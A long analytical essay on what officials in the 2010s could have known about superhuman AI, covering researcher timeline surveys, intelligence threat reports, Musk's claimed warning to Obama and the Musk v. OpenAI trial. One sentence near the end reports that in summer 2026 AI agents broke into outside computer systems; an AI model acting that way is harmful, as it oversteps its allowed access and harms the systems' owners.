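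This plan is reasonable if the warning comes early enough. If preparation takes 30 years and the first clear benchmark appears 10 years before superhuman AI, the grandchildren will understand the problem but won't have time to solve it. Obama's nuclear example is also closer to Bostrom's argument than his directive suggests. The algorithm does harm because it is very good at a single job, which Obama assumed an enemy had given it. Defences against hackers would help against such a program, whoever wrote it, if it was trying to break in from outside. They would help much less if its legitimate operators had set the bad goal and already given it access.

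## How far off capable machines were, and what officials could have known

People who wanted governments to prepare for superhuman AI and people who wanted them to wait both relied on a guess about when it would arrive. Ng was right to compare the problem with overpopulation on Mars if superhuman AI was centuries away, but Obama's plan to watch for a benchmark was risky if it might arrive within thirty years. Although no official could have settled the question, anyone who looked into it before 2016 would have found several surveys, a study of past forecasts and some reports by the government's own analysts.

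### What researchers expected

The 29 researchers whose answers Beckstead and Ord reported were part of a larger survey. Müller and Bostrom questioned four groups between November 2012 and the spring of 2013, inviting 549 people and getting 170 replies (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). They published a short version of the paper in 2014, early enough for officials of the period to use.

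Müller and Bostrom asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They avoided familiar terms such as "artificial intelligence" because they thought these would link the questionnaire to particular groups or opinions. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that such a machine would exist, assuming that nothing seriously disrupted science. The dates below are medians.

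| Group | Replies | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Participants in two 2012 conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
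| The 100 most-cited AI researchers | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| Everyone | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The bottom row, which combines the groups, is the easiest to quote but probably the least useful, because 72 of the 170 replies came from the conferences on general AI. Participants there were committed to building it and had more reason than most to think it near. The other three groups put the even chance at 2048 or 2050, up to ten years later than the combined date. An official who wanted the view of the wider field should have used those later dates.

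The 90% date is also too early, because Müller and Bostrom's averages left out the 28 people who answered "never". If "never" counts as later than any year, the median moves from halfway to about 60% of the way through the named years, ordered from earliest to latest, which puts it some time after 2075. The 50% date hardly changes, because only seven people answered "never" to that question.

A more serious worry is that people who thought the subject silly did not reply. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher known for his criticism of AI, told the organisers that the questionnaire was biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random from two of the groups and pressed them by personal email, and three answered. The two from the most-cited group expected the machine earlier than that group's median, which does not support the worry, but Müller and Bostrom accepted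 that the replies were too few to justify a confident judgement.

Müller and Bostrom also asked what would happen after machines reached the human level. The most-cited researchers saw a 5% chance that machines would greatly surpass people in most professions within two years, and a 50% chance within thirty. Müller and Bostrom confirm that this group's 8% for "existential catastrophe" was an average. The average was 6% in the Greek association, 18% among the philosophy conference's participants and 24% among those working on general AI. Because the highest figure came from people trying to build general AI, it is harder to dismiss the fear as the view of outsiders. However, people who expect a technology to be very powerful will also expect it to have larger effects, both good and bad. Those working on general AI also gave a higher chance of an "extremely good" result than the most-cited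 researchers did.

### The record of past forecasts

The older polls that Müller and Bostrom collected only partly support AI researchers' reputation for always predicting human-level machines in about twenty years. In a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists in the early 1970s, 18% expected such a machine within twenty years, while 44% chose fifty years or longer. At a 2006 conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary, the organisers asked when machines would simulate learning "and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of the 123 people who answered, 41% chose more than fifty years and 41% chose never.

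Only six years separate that vote from the survey in which most groups named a date around 2050. AI had not changed enough in that time to explain the difference. "Every other aspect" of intelligence is a far higher standard than doing most jobs as well as a typical person, and the two audiences were different. An official who saw only one of these polls would have had little idea how much the answer depended on the question.

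*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) studied individual predictions about AI. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, the non-profit later renamed MIRI, had collected 257 made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for a machine with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint where the author had given a range. The dates varied widely, and experts often differed by fifty years. Armstrong and Sotala classed 62 of the predictions as expert, and 21 of those gave a date 16 to 25 years ahead. They called this weak evidence that experts tend to predict a date that far ahead. Fifteen predictions had already failed, and their dates had been about as far ahead as those in the other predictions.

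They also tested a popular explanation, that forecasters predict capable machines will arrive just before their own deaths so that the machines can save them. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Only 12 of these fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so the explanation does not hold.

There are good reasons to expect poor forecasts of human-level AI. Psychologists have found that expert judgement works best on repeated tasks with quick feedback. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether it rained, but somebody who predicts human-level AI in 2040 learns nothing useful for decades. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished between problems that need only money and work ("grind") and those that need new ideas ("insight"). People can often estimate how long a large project of the first kind will take, such as making a video game. Hardly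 anyone tries to say when mathematicians will prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem from the nineteenth century, because the proof needs an idea that nobody has had. Many forecasters assumed that AI would arrive once computers were as powerful as brains, without showing that it needed no new ideas.

The paper's most striking claim was that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts. This was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the public data had no column separating experts from others. The two researchers had apparently used a column that recorded how people arrived at their predictions, in which "expert authority" was one of the possible entries. Several people, including the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, therefore appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction,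 and Armstrong sorted the predictions again:

| Who made the prediction | AI 10–25 years away | AI more than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in artificial general intelligence | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ, though the data are sparse. Ordinary AI researchers predicted a date about twenty years away roughly half as often as those working on general AI, so the joke about twenty years fits some researchers much better than others. But the correction did not appear until May 2016. An official who consulted the paper between 2012 and 2015 would have read that experts had nothing to add, and could not easily have known that this finding came from a misread spreadsheet. The wide disagreement and the lack of feedback did not depend on the misread column, and they were reason enough to distrust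 any single date.

### Why both sides could cite the same evidence

Advocates of government action could point out that leading researchers saw a 10% chance of such a machine by about 2024 and an even chance by 2050. Those who preferred to wait could reply that the middle estimate was nearly forty years away, that earlier predicted dates had passed, and that the researchers had no proven skill at forecasting. Both sides could quote accurate figures and still disagree about whether a 10% chance is large. That depends on the potential harm and the cost of preparing for it, which can't be learned from a survey of dates.

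The poor record of forecasts is a reason to doubt confident late dates as well as early ones. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that people should be much less certain about any date. If the experts who say 2050 are unreliable, capable machines might come in 2100 or not at all, but they might also come in 2030. A sceptic who rejected the survey as unreliable and then told ministers that such machines were certainly a long way off was relying on the same kind of judgement he had rejected. The other side could make the opposite mistake by quoting the 10% as a measurement. Müller and Bostrom wrote that they wanted to "gauge the perception", not to produce well-founded predictions.

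The survey can still show whether an official summary was fair to its evidence. The White House's covering letter of October 2016 called general AI "very unlikely" within 20 years, that is, by 2036. Among the most-cited researchers, a straight line from a 10% chance in 2024 to 50% in 2050 gives, for 2036,

$$10\% + 40\% \times \frac{2036-2024}{2050-2024} \approx 28\%$$

Part of the gap arises because the White House's general AI was a higher standard than the machine described in the survey. Still, 28% is too high to call "very unlikely". "Probably not within 20 years" would have been a safer summary of researchers' views. Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker that later reviewed such forecasts, also discusses a chart of published surveys in which the predicted dates cluster around 2040 to 2050.

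### Robots under manufacturing

The American government had its own forecasters in the National Intelligence Council, whose *Global Trends 2030* (2012) was the fifth in a series meant to provide a framework for thinking about the future. The council looked about 15 years ahead and separated "megatrends", which it thought likely to continue, from "game-changers", whose course was less certain.

New technology was one of the game-changers in Global Trends 2030. *Reflections on Global Trends 2030* (2014), a blogger's summary, groups the key technologies under information technology, manufacturing and automation (including robotics and 3D printing), vital resources, and health. A summary by Defense Media Network, a trade publisher, lists remote and autonomous vehicles alongside robotics. Under information technology, it mentions "big data", along with processing power and storage that were becoming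 almost free.

The council had therefore noticed much of what mattered, including cheap computing and large collections of data. In the same year, the Toronto team expected these two things to improve its network without any new idea. But the council put them in one group and robots in another, and had no group for machine intelligence itself. This arrangement made it easy to think about a factory with fewer workers, or about companies and governments that knew more about people, but gave readers no obvious place to ask what would happen if computers used all that data to learn.

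In 2012 a chapter on general AI would have been mostly speculation, and the lack of a heading does not mean the National Intelligence Council dismissed the danger. The publication schedule did more damage. The council published *Global Trends* every four years to inform an incoming or returning president, so the next edition did not appear until January 2017. Between the two editions, deep learning went from one entry in the ImageNet contest to near-total dominance. In the 2017 edition, the council dropped the year from the title because it conveyed "a false precision". It also reminded readers that the series was neither the official view of the intelligence agencies nor American policy.

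Later reports in the series did give the subject a heading. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Global Trends 2040* defines artificial general intelligence as a system that may one day match a person's "understanding and learning capacity". It includes a chart that runs from an aeroplane's autopilot through spam filters and facial recognition to general intelligence, whose emergence is marked "unclear". The council could have drawn much the same chart in 2012, when nearly everything on it already existed and the emergence of general intelligence was just as unclear.

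### The annual threat statements

The Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the American intelligence agencies, gives Congress an annual threat assessment that carries far more weight than foresight reports. Its openings from the first half of the decade give a fair idea of its priorities. The *Annual Threat Assessment of the US Intelligence Community* (2010, Iran Watch's copy) opened with computer networks and called the country's information infrastructure "severely threatened". A year later, the *Prepared Statement by Director of National Intelligence James Clapper* (Clapper, 2011) put terrorism, the spread of weapons and foreign spying first. The *Worldwide Threat Assessment of the US Intelligence Community* (Clapper, 2013) stressed how fast threats were changing, and mentioned cyber and financial weapons, climate and disease.

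These priorities were reasonable. Hostile governments were breaking into American networks in those years, while the best AI systems were naming objects in photographs and playing video games.

By February 2016 AI had an entry of its own. Clapper (2016), in *Worldwide Threat Assessment of the US Intelligence Community*, placed it second in the chapter on cyber and technology, after household and industrial devices connected to the internet. He noted that the order of topics did not necessarily show their importance. He distinguished "narrow" systems, such as speech recognition, from "general" ones, "perhaps still decades away", that would copy many aspects of human thought. He then listed what might follow as people used AI more widely:

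- greater vulnerability to cyber attack;
- difficulty in working out who was responsible for an attack;
- better foreign weapons and intelligence systems;
- accidents, and disputes over who should pay for them;
- unemployment.

Clapper gave the most space to deception. He wrote that false data and unexpected behaviour by algorithms had already caused large swings in the stock market, and that an enemy who misled an automated system might damage power supplies or military networks in ways that people would not quickly understand. The Next Web (2016) highlighted the same danger. Clapper's point was better than much of what officials wrote about AI at the time, because it concerned how systems fail and not just who owns them. A learned system can be accurate on ordinary inputs and still give wrong answers to inputs designed to fool it.

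Every item on the list is a familiar problem that AI might make worse. Clapper mentioned general AI only to say that it was far off, and described no danger from it. His "perhaps" was more careful than the White House's "very unlikely" eight months later, but in a statement about present dangers, "decades away" served as a reason not to discuss general AI further. The entry also came more than five years after the 2010 crash showed that trading programs could do such damage, although the agencies were not responsible for share prices.

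### A five-year window

Britain's nearest equivalent for domestic emergencies was the National Risk Register, the public version of a confidential Cabinet Office assessment. Officials described a reasonable worst case for each danger, such as a flu pandemic or a coastal flood. They estimated how likely it was in the next five years and scored the harm it would do, including deaths, economic damage and disruption to daily life.

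A five-year limit suits the register's main purpose, since hospitals and fire services have to decide what to buy and whom to train, but it works badly for a danger that builds slowly, as the survey's results show. The most-cited researchers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2050 and, on average, an 8% chance of catastrophe if it ever existed. Multiplying the two gives 4%, or 1 in 25.

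Now suppose that a civil servant in 2013 had applied the five-year limit. If the 10% chance by 2024 built up evenly, about 4.5% of it fell before 2018. A catastrophe would presumably need a machine far beyond people, and the researchers saw only a 5% chance of one within two years of the first. Keeping the 8% for simplicity,

$$0.045 \times 0.05 \times 0.08 \approx 0.00018$$

or about 1 in 5,500. The same opinions produce a risk more than 200 times smaller, because nearly all of it lies outside the window.

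These inputs are guesses, so nobody should read 1 in 5,500 as an estimate. But a chance of that size would deserve attention for a disaster that killed everyone, so the time limit alone did not force officials to leave it out of the register. They would also have needed a worst case that emergency planners could do something about, and nobody knew how a county council could prepare for a superhuman machine. Revising the register would not have helped much either, because a danger thirty years away stays beyond the five-year limit for the first twenty-five years, when slow research would be most useful.

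### What the Pentagon's research agency knew

Around the start of the decade, the American government funded a programme on deep learning through DARPA, the agency that had earlier paid for the research behind Siri. DARPA's *Deep Learning* lists lead researchers at institutions including Stanford, New York University, the University of Montreal, Pennsylvania State University and the University of California, Berkeley. DARPA's leaflet on the programme mentions structure such as "cause-and-effect", which suggests that the programme aimed well beyond labelling photographs.

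According to DARPA, the programme produced many of the techniques behind the later rise of AI, and Google, Microsoft and Facebook used them in services such as image recognition. DARPA is not a neutral judge of its own success, and the Toronto result also had other origins. But the government clearly had people who understood deep learning well enough to fund it before it was fashionable.

The knowledge of DARPA's programme managers spread most visibly to industry. The agency's job was to create technical surprises for other countries, not to warn other officials about what a technology might become. The closest thing in the published record to a link with those officials is the Defense Science Board's praise of machine learning in July 2012, which the board meant as a reason for the armed forces to use more of it. With advice from a DARPA programme manager, *Global Trends 2030* could have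 put cheap computing, large data sets and machine learning under one heading. It still could not have given a date when a machine would match people, because the researchers DARPA was funding did not know.

### The forecasts seen from 2026

AI programs of 2026 write working software, hold long conversations and solve mathematical problems at research level. They probably still fall short of what Müller and Bostrom asked about, because "most human professions" include nursing, cooking and building, which no machine does as well as a typical person. The respondents' median date for a 10% chance of such a machine was 2022, and that year passed without one. This does not count against their forecast, which implied a 90% chance of that outcome. Their date for a 50% chance is still 14 to 24 years away.

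Today's forecasters have far more evidence but disagree nearly as much. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reported a median date of 2050 from its expert panel, assuming the machine arrives before 2100. In July 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus listed October 2032 for the "first general AI system". In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI set a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher, which is a company goal rather than a forecast.

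Different definitions explain some of the gap between forecasts. The institute's panel had to consider a machine better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, which is a harder test than matching a typical worker in most of those occupations. A researcher who gives 2050 for the harder test may well expect a machine to pass the easier one sooner. After allowing for such differences, informed people still disagree by about two decades, so it would be unfair to blame officials in 2013 for not having a date.

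The main thing officials could not have known was which methods would lead to capable machines. Müller and Bostrom asked respondents which approaches might contribute most, and let them choose several. Cognitive science came first with 48%, followed by neural networks with 40%, faster hardware with 37% and large data sets with 36%. A third chose methods that were still completely unknown. All of them answered after the Toronto network won the ImageNet contest. That win may now look like an obvious turning point, because the same family of methods went on to handle language and computer code. The experts of the time did not know this would happen, and an official who had bet on neural networks in 2013 would have been right only by luck.

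Officials could have learned other things without luck. By the end of 2014 they could have read the survey, the study of past forecasts and the ImageNet results. These showed that "decades away" was an opinion with a wide margin of error and that somebody should check it more often than every four years, though they did not show that a superhuman machine was near.

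## Whether the warnings reached those who could act

Officials who had not read a survey of AI researchers could still have heard about the danger from someone who feared it. At least one warning certainly reached a government. The British government's scientific advisers asked Beckstead and Ord for their chapter, published it and replied to it in their own report, so both the warning and the reply are public.

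Elon Musk has said for years that he met President Obama alone and warned him about AI. If he did, Obama heard the warning more than a year before the White House published its report on AI, and his inaction would have been deliberate rather than due to ignorance. Musk's credibility here depends partly on when he first told the story and on whether any record from the time supports it.

### Musk's accounts of the meeting

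*Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023), an extract from Isaacson's biography of Musk, traces Musk's worry about AI to a 2012 conversation with Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. Musk said that a colony on Mars might preserve human consciousness after a world war or an asteroid strike, and Hassabis told him to add AI to his list of threats. Musk then invested $5 million in DeepMind so that he could monitor its work. In 2013 he argued about the danger with Larry Page of Google, who thought that machines surpassing people would be the next stage of evolution. When Google bought DeepMind, Page agreed to set up a safety council with Musk as a member, but it met only once. Musk then held a series of dinners on AI safety and asked President Obama for a meeting.

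Musk has described that meeting at least four times. In the earliest known account, from September 2018, he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that he had warned Obama directly. TimesLIVE's *Don't blame the dagga* (2018) reported the remark that month, and Sportskeeda's *Joe Rogan shares "2050 documentary" clip of Elon Musk warning governors* quotes it. He repeated the claim on Twitter in April 2023, and Mollman's *Elon Musk agrees A.I. will hit people ‘like an asteroid’* (2023) reproduced the post. Isaacson's extract followed in September.

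In April 2026 Musk told the story under oath in his lawsuit against OpenAI. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* quotes part of the testimony, and Telecom Live's *Elon Musk’s testimony against Sam Altman in OpenAI trial* paraphrases more of it.

| Account | Purpose of the meeting | Obama's response |
|---|---|---|
| Podcast, September 2018 | "Just for one reason", to warn about AI | "He certainly listened" |
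| Twitter post, April 2023 | "Not to promote Tesla or SpaceX, but to encourage AI regulation" | Not mentioned |
| Biography, September 2023 | To explain the risk and suggest regulation | "Obama got it", but would not act |
| Testimony, April 2026 | "I really just wanted to warn him about AI" | Did not think AI was good enough yet to seem frighteningly clever |

The four accounts largely agree on the purpose. The 2018 version helps Musk most because he gave it more than five years before he sued OpenAI, so he can't have invented it for the lawsuit. But even that version came three years after the meeting, when he was already well known for warning about AI and the story suited him.

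The accounts differ more on Obama's response. "Obama got it" suggests that the president accepted the argument and then let it drop. In the testimony, as Telecom Live paraphrases it, Obama was not very impressed by the technology. Both could be true, since a person can follow an argument about the future and still see no urgency in it. The testimony also fits Obama's 2016 *Wired* interview, in which he said superhuman AI was still a long way off. But the interview is only weak support, because Musk could have read it before he testified in 2026.

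How we judge Obama depends on whether the warnings convinced him. If they did and he did nothing, he put other business ahead of a danger to humanity. Otherwise, he shared many leading researchers' view of the technology.

### Records from the time

Obama's presidential library has released photographs of Musk in response to a freedom of information request. Its description of them, *Photographs and Video of Elon Musk (22-16594-F)*, lists visits by Musk to the White House on 7 April 2014 and 21 May 2015. The second visit was in the month that Isaacson gives for the private meeting.

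A news article, *obama library releases photos of elon musk with former president* (2023), reports that the library processed 541 photographs, which include a one-on-one meeting between Obama and Musk in the Oval Office. Another picture, taken at the White House, shows Obama holding the 18–24 May 2015 issue of *Bloomberg Businessweek*, which had a photograph of Musk as a boy on its cover. The visit of 21 May fell in that week, so the picture is very probably from that day.

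The date of the Oval Office picture is less certain. It could show the 2014 visit. If Musk had only one private meeting with Obama as president, as he wrote in 2023, and it took place in May 2015, then the picture must show that meeting. But this reasoning uses Musk's account to date the picture, which is then used as evidence for his account. The picture also can't show what the two men discussed, and the library warns that its set is "selective, not necessarily all-inclusive".

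After Musk's post, Mollman mentions that Obama had dinner with Musk in San Francisco in February 2015. This was a separate occasion from the private meeting, though a reader could easily confuse the two. Haute Living's *President Obama, Marc Benioff and Elon Musk Dine At Spruce* (2015) dates the dinner to 13 February and names the software executive Marc Benioff as host. Business Insider's *Here's where President Obama dined with Elon Musk and Marc Benioff* reports that about a dozen big names from the technology industry were there. Obama had spent that day at a cybersecurity summit at Stanford, according to CBS News, so computers may well have come up at dinner, but Musk would not have had him to himself.

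The library also lists a private White House dinner for scientific leaders on 23 March. Musk was presumably there, since the request was for pictures of him. He therefore had up to three chances to talk to Obama within fourteen weeks, two of them in front of other people. The other guests could say whether he raised AI at dinner, but not what he said in the Oval Office.

The White House visitor logs are unlikely to settle what the meeting was for. The Center for Public Integrity's *White House Visitor Logs Riddled with Holes* cites an informative entry for the astronaut Buzz Aldrin, who had come to join the president's flight to the Kennedy Space Center. But it found that the logs revealed much less about the purpose of nearly half of the 300-odd private meetings they listed with Obama. The article's examples are from 2010, and staff may have kept better records later. Even so, an entry for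 21 May 2015 might only confirm a visit that the photographs already prove. A briefing note, or the memory of an aide who prepared the meeting, would be much better evidence.

### The meeting in court

Musk accused Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the company of betraying a promise to run OpenAI as a non-profit. He wanted up to $134 billion in damages, the removal of both men and the reversal of OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit business, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*.

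*Elon Musk Testifies That He Started OpenAI to Prevent a ‘Terminator Outcome’* reports that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, told jurors in his opening statement that Musk had lobbied governments for rules on artificial general intelligence and had met Obama. "But the government was not stepping up," Molo said, and so Musk "felt he had to do something." The story was useful to Musk's case because it made him look like a donor with a public purpose who had tried the proper authorities first.

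OpenAI had the opposite interest. Its lawyers argued that Musk had wanted control of the company and was suing to help xAI, the rival he launched in 2023, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. A private warning to the president that did not benefit Tesla or SpaceX would have weakened that argument. Axios reports that OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt asked Musk in cross-examination whether anyone else had "ever made the claim" that the meeting was about AI safety, but it does not report an answer.

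The judge reminded the jury that a lawyer's question is not evidence. Still, Savitt had good reason not to ask it if he knew of an aide who would back Musk up, so OpenAI's lawyers had probably found nobody who did. Savitt also did not suggest in the question that the meeting never took place or that it was about something else, although a witness who remembered the hour being spent on another subject, such as rockets, would have been very useful to OpenAI.

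The court ruled without deciding what Musk had told Obama. AP's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026) reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had told the lawyers "this is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence". On 18 May the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims.

The trial produced some evidence about how reliable Musk's memory is. Savitt confronted him with a 2023 tweet in which he claimed to have given OpenAI $100 million, more than twice the $38 million he had stated in an earlier deposition. Musk conceded that he had been mistaken. He wrote his post about Obama in the same year, and in it he also described his own good works.

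On the other hand, even Musk's opponents agreed that he was worried. Josh Achiam of OpenAI testified that in 2018 Musk wanted to build general AI very fast because he was "very worried" about what somebody else would do with it, and that Musk called him a "jackass" for challenging the plan. Achiam's stake in OpenAI was worth more than $50 million, so he had no reason to flatter Musk. Isaacson quotes Altman, before the lawsuit, calling Musk a jerk but adding, "I think he does really care". The judge observed that Musk was building a company "in the exact same space" despite the risks, which is a fair point about his conduct after 2023 but has little bearing on what he said in 2015.

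Musk therefore probably raised AI with Obama. He testified that he had talked about its safety to "anyone and everyone", and remembered his brother telling him it was a "buzzkill", so he is unlikely to have avoided the subject with the president. There is only Musk's word for how Obama responded, and for his claims that AI was the only reason for the meeting, that he asked for regulation, and that he spent an hour on it. The claim that AI was the only reason is the most doubtful, because the two men had other things to discuss, such as Musk's rocket company, whose launch facility Obama had toured in 2010.

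### The letter that Altman and Musk held back

On 25 May 2015, four days after Musk's visit to the White House, Altman emailed him that he had been wondering whether people could be stopped from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, Altman wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator, with a non-profit holding the technology for the world, and added that they would obviously "comply with/aggressively support all regulation". Musk replied, "Probably worth a conversation". The exchange is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Neither man mentioned Obama, though Musk's reply was too short for his omission to mean much.

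Isaacson writes that Musk turned to Altman after Obama disappointed him. The timing fits, but in these emails Altman, not Musk, proposes the laboratory. The two may have discussed it before.

A month later, on 24 June, Altman sent Musk a five-point plan for what became OpenAI. The fifth point was about "the regulation letter", which both men evidently already knew about. Altman thought they should wait for the laboratory "to get going", after which he could release the letter with a message that the work had made him think about what constraints the world needed for safety. He was happy to leave Musk off as a signatory and suspected more people would support the letter once it was out. Musk answered, "Agree on all". Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk* reproduces the exchange from the court papers.

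In these emails, neither man said what the letter asked for or whom it addressed. Altman had called for regulation in his blog posts that spring, so he probably had something similar in mind.

There were sensible reasons to wait. People who ask for limits on a technology they are building are harder to dismiss as ignorant outsiders, and they show that they are willing to accept the limits themselves. But waiting also had a drawback that Altman did not mention. In June he and Musk had no laboratory to protect. Once they had one, a legislator could reasonably suspect them of wanting rules that would slow Google down.

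In the same email, Altman proposed that a foundation own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". Where it was unclear what that meant, five people would decide in the meantime: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, and two other technology billionaires, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. In November he planned to require the board's consent before the laboratory released any technology that might endanger humanity. A board like this can act faster than a legislature and may understand the technology better. But it could bind only its own laboratory, not Google, and the laboratory was started out of fear of what Google might do.

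It is unclear whether Altman ever released the letter. OpenAI's launch on 11 December 2015 would have been a natural occasion to do so. Three days earlier, he and Musk exchanged drafts of the announcement's opening paragraphs, which Musk expected the press to quote most. In the drafts, they promised to spread AI widely and to work free of any duty to make money, but did not mention regulation.

This makes Molo's account incomplete. Less than five weeks after the White House visit, Musk agreed to postpone a letter about regulation. If he had already given up on Obama, he had a reason to publish it, since it could also reach Congress, the press and the candidates to succeed Obama. The government was not acting, but two of the people best placed to press it had decided to build before asking it to regulate.

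### Joi Ito's lunch at the White House

Obama certainly discussed AI with another visitor, Joi Ito of the MIT Media Lab, who had lunch with him on 8 October 2015. Ito said in Slice of MIT's *Media Lab Director Joi Ito on Obama and AI* that Sam Kass, a Media Lab fellow who had advised the White House on nutrition, helped bring about the lunch by recommending him to the president. Four officials joined them: Megan Smith, the government's chief technology officer; her deputy, Alexander Macgillivray; Mikey Dickerson, who ran the US Digital Service; and Jason Goldman, the White House's chief digital officer.

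This account is easier to trust than Musk's. Ito gave it about a year after the lunch, while Obama was still in office, and named four people who could have contradicted him. He also had less to gain from it. According to Ito, Obama asked for him as a partner in the *Wired* conversation and referred to the lunch several times. The magazine's readers could see that Ito had been invited back.

But nothing in Ito's account suggests that he warned the president about superhuman AI. He listed AI among many subjects, including the history of the internet and MIT. The one exchange he recounted was about his laboratory's motto, which he had changed from "Demo or Die" to "Deploy or Die". Obama suggested working on the messaging, and Ito shortened the motto to "Deploy".

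When the interviewer asked what concerned him about AI, Ito named biased training data and the question of who should help make AI policy. He also said he agreed with everything Obama had said in the *Wired* conversation, so he presumably shared the president's lack of alarm. The lunch probably made the president better informed about AI and more interested in it, but not more worried about extinction.

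### Private audience, public letter, invited advice

Each way of reaching a government had a different weakness. Musk spoke privately with the president, but he has not described leaving a document behind or agreeing on an official to pursue the matter. A president hears many alarming things in a week, and even a warning he found persuasive could easily have led to nothing without a document that someone had to answer. Ito's lunch was better in this respect because the people at the table ran much of the government's technology work and could have followed up the next morning, but the lunch lacked a specific request.

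A public letter leaves a text that anyone can check, and it can reach officials its writers have never met. But nobody has to reply, and its usefulness to a government depends on what the writers request. The researchers did not ask governments for a law in their letter of January 2015, and another letter that might have included such a request was on hold until a laboratory opened.

Beckstead and Ord had no access to a head of government, but an official had invited their advice and so had some obligation to respond. Walport and Craig's response was thin, at one paragraph, but it still shows which part of the argument they accepted and which they passed over. Outsiders cannot tell this about the Oval Office meeting.

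This comparison favours written warnings partly because they survive. Other people may have warned ministers and presidents in private and never talked about it, and Musk's meeting is famous largely because he kept bringing it up. The known cases are therefore a poor guide to how often people gave private warnings. They are a slightly better guide to what those warnings achieved, because a private warning that changed policy would probably have left some trace in the policy. Musk does not claim that his warning changed policy.

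### Obama's remarks in 2026

Obama spoke about AI at a private fundraising event on 10 September 2026. Reuters' *Obama voices caution on AI, urges Democrats to tackle it, NYT says* (2026) relays a *New York Times* report based on a partial transcript from Obama's office. He said AI was "moving very fast in private hands" and could be dangerous "if we don't get on top of it". He urged Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House of Representatives, to start "a very public conversation" about a policy framework if the party won the House in November. He also wanted the 2028 presidential candidates to make AI a central issue, with a clear plan for its safety and economic effects.

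This advice was much more urgent than the light touch he had favoured in 2016. That summer, AI agents had broken into outside computer systems, and safety researchers had resigned from their companies in alarm. Those events explain the change well enough without treating it as a delayed effect of Musk's warning.

Reuters reports no comment from Obama on the 2015 meeting. It is unclear whether he has ever described it, though he could confirm or correct most of Musk's story.

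## What institutions could take in, and what else shaped the judgement

Even if the warnings about superhuman AI had convinced the officials who heard them, someone would still have had to check the argument, and an office would have had to take charge and find something useful to do. Several explanations for the small official response are practical. Congress had closed its technology office, no department was responsible for AI in general, and governments wanted the industry to grow. Other explanations concern the warnings themselves, which came mostly from outsiders and described something that had never happened. In several cases, governments managed to act elsewhere under the same conditions, which weakens the corresponding explanations.

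### Congress without its technology office

In the 1960s, members of Congress complained that they had to judge scientific programmes on the word of the scientists who would spend the money. In 1972 Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to give it "early indications" of the good and bad effects of new technology. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, a board of six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, set the OTA's policies. Committee chairs and the board could ask for a study, and the director could start one after consulting the board. The staff set out the options and left the choice to Congress. In just over two decades they produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents, on a budget that peaked at $21.3 million in 1995.

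OTA had examined AI as early as 1985, when a report for House committees used it as one of four case studies of research in information technology, along with computer architecture, fibre optics and software engineering. The wider report covered foreign research programmes, the supply of skilled people and changes in research institutions. These are questions about keeping up with other countries, so the report gives little reason to think that OTA would have asked whether people might lose control of machines, had it survived.

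Congress stopped funding the office in 1995, while it was cutting the size of government. Critics said the office duplicated other agencies' work and that its studies often arrived after the decisions they were meant to inform. Some Republicans also thought it was biased, especially after it criticised President Reagan's plan for a ballistic missile shield. The office closed on 29 September 1995, according to *In Memoriam* (Houghton, 1995).

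Congress never repealed the law that set up the Office of Technology Assessment, so it could have reopened the office by funding it. Rush Holt, a congressman who had beaten IBM's Watson at *Jeopardy!* in February 2011, proposed this in July. He asked for $2.5 million from a fund for the House's historic buildings. The House turned him down, and again in May 2014.

Members who wanted to close the office had argued that other bodies could do its work. The main replacement was the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress and published its first technology assessment in 2002. From 2010 to 2015 it published five, on detecting explosives on passenger trains, climate engineering, neutron detectors, nuclear reactors and the use of water in energy production. It published none between September 2011 and July 2015, when deep learning came to dominate the ImageNet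 contest. GAO published its first assessment of AI in March 2018.

In July 2011 the GAO, which works for Congress, reported on technology for deliberately altering the planet's climate. Nobody had used this technology on a large scale, and it could affect everyone. The report shows that the GAO could study a speculative, worldwide subject, which suggests that Congress had the means to examine a danger like superhuman AI, although the GAO did not take up AI.

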